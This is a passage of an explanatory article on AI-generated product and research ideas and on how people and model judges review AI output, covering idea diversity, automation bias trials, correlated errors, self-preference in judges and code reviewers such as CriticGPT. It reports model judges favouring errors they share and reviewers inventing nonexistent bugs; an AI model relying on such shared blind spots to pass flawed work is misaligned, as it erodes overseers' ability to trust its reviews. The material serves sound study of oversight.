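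Nobody built or sold these products, so the result is comparable to the first set of ratings for the research ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which average purchase intent was the best indicator of a product's future value. But that study came before language models, and a proxy that works for people's ideas may be biased in favour of a model's. To find out, somebody would have to develop products from both sets of ideas and compare their sales.

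### Why the best idea matters more than the average

A company that plans to launch one product can throw away its bad ideas, so the quality of its best idea matters more than the average quality. The quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies.

Suppose source A produces ideas worth $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000, so about two-thirds of them are worth between $45,000 and $55,000. Source B's ideas are worth only $40,000 on average, but their standard deviation is $10,000. If the values follow normal distributions, the best of n ideas is worth, on average,

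mean + mₙ × standard deviation

where mₙ is about 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Number of ideas | Best idea from A | Best idea from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $57,700 | $55,400 |
| 100 | $62,500 | $65,100 |
| 1,000 | $66,200 | $72,400 |

Source B's best idea is better than source A's once there are about 30 ideas from each, even though B's typical idea is worse. Repetition lowers the value of a source's best idea, because duplicates don't count as extra attempts. If 100 ideas from A include only 20 different ones, its best idea is worth about $59,300 instead of $62,500.

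However, the table assumes that the company can recognise the best idea. Suppose it has to choose by ratings, and let r be the correlation between an idea's rating and its true value, which is 1 for perfect ratings and 0 for useless ones. In this simple model, the top-rated idea is worth, on average,

mean + r × mₙ × standard deviation

With 100 ideas and r at 0.3, the company gets $53,800 from source A and $47,500 from source B. Source B earns more only if r is above about 0.8. Where ratings predict results as weakly as they did for the research ideas, a company would do better with the source that has the higher average. Accepting a lower average to get a wider spread makes sense only when the company has a good way to find the best idea.

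In the product study, the ratings for all three groups of ideas varied by about the same amount, so GPT-4's higher average also meant higher ratings among the best ideas. The students explored areas that GPT-4 missed, but their ideas tended to have lower purchase intent the further they were from the nearest GPT-4 idea. The students and GPT-4 had equal numbers of ideas above the median on both novelty and purchase intent.

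### How similar are a model's ideas?

*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (2023) did not establish how similar GPT-4's ideas were to one another. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) reported that GPT-4's ideas were less varied than those from groups of people unless the prompt encouraged variety.

Researchers usually measure this with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two texts with the same meaning should have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated texts close to 0. Terwiesch and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.22 between pairs of student ideas, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for GPT-4 given examples. Most of the difference remained after a model rewrote all the ideas, so it came mainly from content rather than style.

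They also found less variety among AI ideas in data from three other studies. They cite a creative writing experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in which generative AI made individual pieces more creative but the collection less diverse.

A company may not get real variety by using several models, because different models tend to produce similar ideas, according to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about success.

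In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is smaller than it looks. The original paper's baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas like these had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original paper, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs this similar are therefore still two to three times as common as they would be if every pair had different ideas.

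They also checked answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% of them. However, people have used this metaphor since antiquity, and neither team has a set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The evidence on product ideas is stronger in this respect, because the students wrote theirs before ChatGPT existed.

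### Methods for getting more variety

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways to make a model's product ideas more varied. In the table, diversity is 1 minus the average similarity, so higher numbers mean more variety. Every method except pooling used GPT-4o.

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| Ideas pooled from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| A different random persona for each batch, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
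| A new solution to a problem a student had identified | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint for each batch | 0.735 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| Each idea made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| One idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

Pooling brought diversity almost to the students' level. But the best of the four models scored 0.756 on its own, so the main benefit of pooling was that nobody had to know in advance which model to use. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' warning that different models often produce the same ideas.

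Two of the methods made the results worse. Making the ideas bolder led to many similar additions, especially scents. Starting a fresh session for each idea probably failed because the model had no record of its earlier ideas, so it kept repeating the most likely ones.

These tests measured variety but not purchase intent, so they don't show whether a company would end up with a better product. Variety in the embeddings can also overstate the number of new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues used prompts that discouraged clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors a model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

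Another option is to generate more ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from each student idea to the nearest model idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. Some student ideas remained far from any model idea.

### From a long list to a commitment

Team members can also write down their own ideas before they see the model's, so that the model's usual ideas don't influence them. This seems sensible and takes little effort, but none of these studies compared it with showing people the model's ideas first. The closest evidence is the test in which GPT-4o solved problems that students had identified in 2021. It shows that problems chosen by people can increase the variety of a model's ideas, but the students never worked with the model.

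Grouping duplicates before anyone reads them can save a lot of time. Si and colleagues' agent reduced 4,000 ideas to about 200 by discarding those with a similarity above 0.8 to another idea, a threshold they chose after looking at examples. The threshold needs checking for each task and embedding model, because Schaeffer and colleagues found many pairs above 0.8 that expressed different ideas. If the software groups similar ideas instead of deleting them, a reader can still recover one that is in the wrong group.

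The last step is to run cheap pilots before committing to a full project. In the research studies, reviewing a proposal cost about $50, while carrying one out cost about $2,700 in pay, plus computing. At the same $20 an hour, a ten-hour pilot would cost $200, so 20 pilots would cost about as much as one and a half full projects. Nobody in these studies tested how well a ten-hour pilot predicts the result of a hundred hours' work.

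The studies suggest how to design a pilot. It should compare the idea with a simple existing method, because reviewers marked down finished projects that barely beat one. It also has to be large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement, or the team will reject good ideas, as the agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did. The team should also try a few low-rated ideas to check its ratings, as with rejected protein designs.

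## How well people and models review candidates

When a company has people review its model's output, those reviewers also make mistakes. Researchers can measure their error rate by giving reviewers candidates already known to be right or wrong.

### Does a person with a model beat either alone?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person makes a decision after seeing a model's suggestion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

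They reported results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, enough to lift an average person to about the 74th percentile of people working alone. But the combination scored 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

A person and a model together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 results and could be chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting a candidate is a choice from fixed options, so it is the kind of task where the combination did worse.

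Relative ability mattered even more. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when to overrule the AI if they are good at the task themselves, but not otherwise. If so, human review will add less as models become better at the task than their reviewers.

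Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger update on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the team calls this finding exploratory. All the studies were peer-reviewed, so few can have used the newest models.

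### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured its effects in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders who didn't know the physicians' groups gave average scores of 84.9% to the group with sound suggestions and 73.3% to the group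 with some flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups had sound advice on three cases. If they did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from bad advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

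Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product might be wrong less often, and readers might trust it more or less than this one.

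Reviewers may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Their *a* was therefore 90% and their *b* was 56%, so each review multiplied the ratio of correct to wrong ratings by only about 1.6. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after a wrong AI rating (21% of the time) than after a correct one (17%).

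### Testing the remedies

Reviewers can't simply copy a model's judgement if they commit to their own before seeing it. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), delaying the model's suggestion has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least for single decisions. It doesn't always work. In a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three measures intended to make people think harder failed, and they did least for those who dislike effortful thinking.

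A review process can also require reviewers to justify their decisions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which making people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. This is a problem for anyone who reviews all day, because a tired reviewer can type a token reason and move on.

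The evidence on whether AI explanations help reviewers is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations or confidence scores. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this might be simply because they followed a usually correct model more readily, which would hurt them whenever the model was wrong.

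In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI assistant's explanation help people check whether a sentence is accurate. They recruited participants online and compared groups on 280 sentences from Gemini's answers for which the assistant's confidence was low. Different groups saw different parts of the assistant's work: search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score.

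Only search results with quotations improved average accuracy significantly. When the assistant's verdict was right, these results raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

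The quotations stopped helping once people had practice. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the assistant's full output made people less accurate than giving them no help. A company that adopts an aid based on one trial should therefore test it again after its reviewers gain experience.

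A warning specific to each case may work better than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of six of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. Physicians could also come to rely too much on a green light, since it is a machine's suggestion too.

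Planted errors have so far served mainly to measure reviewers' performance. A company can put known bad candidates into its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, which estimates *b* directly. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers become more alert when they expect planted errors. The closest evidence is a 2022 study, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

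### How a model judge works

The assistant in Google DeepMind's experiment could also judge sentences on its own. It worked as follows.

1. The model splits a sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It writes out what the evidence implies for each claim.
5. It rates each claim and then the whole sentence.
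6. The harness runs the model 50 times, discards answers in the wrong format and takes the most common rating.

The judge's confidence is the share of remaining answers that agree with this rating. For example, if 40 answers have the right format and 24 of them rate the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with 60% confidence.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the judge was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one person and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's votes for those sentences and the judge's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also had the search results and quotations.

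This arrangement also saved time. At about 25 ratings an hour and 5.5 ratings per sentence, people would need roughly 420 hours to rate every sentence but only about 60 to rate the 280 sentences. The quotations seem to slow people down, since those who saw them completed about 15 ratings an hour.

### Shared errors and self-preference

A judge that relies on its own knowledge tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

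*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. This experiment shows how something similar can arise without any preference for a familiar style, because a judge will agree with a false claim in a candidate if it would make the same claim itself. It doesn't test whether judges also favour their own writing style.

Using a different company's model as the judge helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that when two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones, even after the researchers allowed for models having the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Correlations between human forecasters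 are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

The effect on a second check is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of two judges accepts a share *b* of wrong candidates and that their verdicts on wrong candidates have a correlation of ρ. The share that both accept is then

b² + ρb(1 − b)

With *b* at 20%, the results are:

| Correlation between the judges | Wrong candidates that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% |
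| 0.77 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

A second judge that is independent of the first removes four-fifths of the first judge's false passes, while a second judge that has a correlation of 0.77 with the first removes less than a fifth. The 0.77 figure comes from forecasts, so it only indicates how large the effect of correlation could be for accept-or-reject verdicts.

Majority votes have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote misses the right answer when most of the models agree on a different one.

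Using several models is more useful when each one points to specific errors that a reader can confirm. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the reviewers together found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the study doesn't show how many a reader would have to check to find those 93 errors.

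### Bugs caught and bugs invented

False alarms were a central problem for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and explained each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that would rank highly.

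CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it made more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. OpenAI could change this tradeoff, but not eliminate it, by adjusting a setting that rewarded longer critiques.

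Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. In effect, the model suggested possible bugs and the person checked them. The 2026 meta-analysis also supports this kind of division of labour.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

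OpenAI's later reviewer, part of its Codex coding tools, can open the whole project and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want to maximise

P(correct) × time saved − time to verify − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

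For example, suppose a real bug would waste an hour later on, a comment takes ten minutes to verify, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes in lost concentration. The reviewer should then comment only when at least 29% sure that the bug is real. If the bug could waste 100 hours, even a 1% chance that it is real would justify a comment.

By December 2025 the tool reviewed every pull request at OpenAI, and developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This is only a rough measure of precision, because a developer can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one. The figure was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. With less compute, the reviewer's ability to find known bugs also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. This may be because the generator and reviewer are the same underlying model and share blind spots, or because the two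 kinds of code contain different kinds of bugs. Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer remains similarly effective on both.

Tests on scientific papers show that AI reviewers differ widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 82% of one group of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine-learning papers. Two open models designed to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors overall, even in their own field. Before relying on a reviewer, a developer therefore has to measure how many errors it finds and how often it raises false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both. Its checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published papers.

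### Comparing ways to arrange a review

Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidates are correct. A reviewer spends 12 minutes on each and, like the *EduPanel* experts, accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 56% of the wrong ones. A model screen accepts 95% of the correct candidates and 40% of the wrong ones. If all their errors are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Reviewer hours |
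|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 720 | 112 | 200 |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 648 | 63 | 366 |
| Two reviewers, either may accept | 792 | 161 | 234 |
| Model screen, then one reviewer | 684 | 45 | 168 |
| One reviewer, then a random audit of 100 verdicts | 744 | 105 | 250 |
| One reviewer, then a second for the riskiest 10% | 713 | 107 | 217 |

Requiring two independent reviewers to both accept a candidate cuts false passes by almost half but nearly doubles the number of correct candidates rejected, from 80 to 152. Requiring only one of them to accept increases false passes but rejects fewer correct candidates. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, or the two may not be independent. Using two reviewers also takes a lot of expert time, as it did for First Proof.

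Having a model screen candidates before a person reads them reduces false passes and saves 32 hours, but it also discards 40 correct candidates that no person will see. Screening saves more time when most candidates are bad, as with Aletheia's attempts at Erdős problems. The estimate of 45 false passes is optimistic, because wrong candidates that pass the model's screen may also be unusually convincing to people. If the reviewer accepted 80% of them instead of 56%, there would be 64 false passes.

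Reviewers also need to look at some cases that the model does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-aid payments. When people checked only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached their target, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. That number rose to 27 when people also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. The AI could not detect some kinds of error.

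**Random audits.** In the example, an auditor spends half an hour on each of 50 accepted and 50 rejected candidates and always judges them correctly. The audit corrects only about seven false passes and 24 wrongful rejections. It is mainly useful for estimating both error rates, especially since wrongful rejections would otherwise go unnoticed. The estimates are rough, since seven errors among 50 accepted candidates are compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 27%.

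The 2026 meta-analysis needed audits of this kind because AI agents had reduced 15,495 records to 420 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. Even if they had found no errors in a sample of 30, the true error rate could have been as high as about 10%.

**Escalation by consequence.** A second reading of the riskiest 10% takes about 17 hours and prevents only five false passes, but those five would do the most harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of how to decide which candidates to check in full. Checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. If a missed error wasted only one hour, the threshold would be 45%.

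Checking everything lightly may not be a good substitute. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

The model's confidence can't replace a judgement about how much harm a mistake could do. In Google DeepMind's experiment, no person checked the sentences where the judge's confidence was above the threshold, and about 8% of those verdicts were wrong. One of those errors could be about a drug dose, so a company would have to send sentences about doses to a person however confident the judge was.
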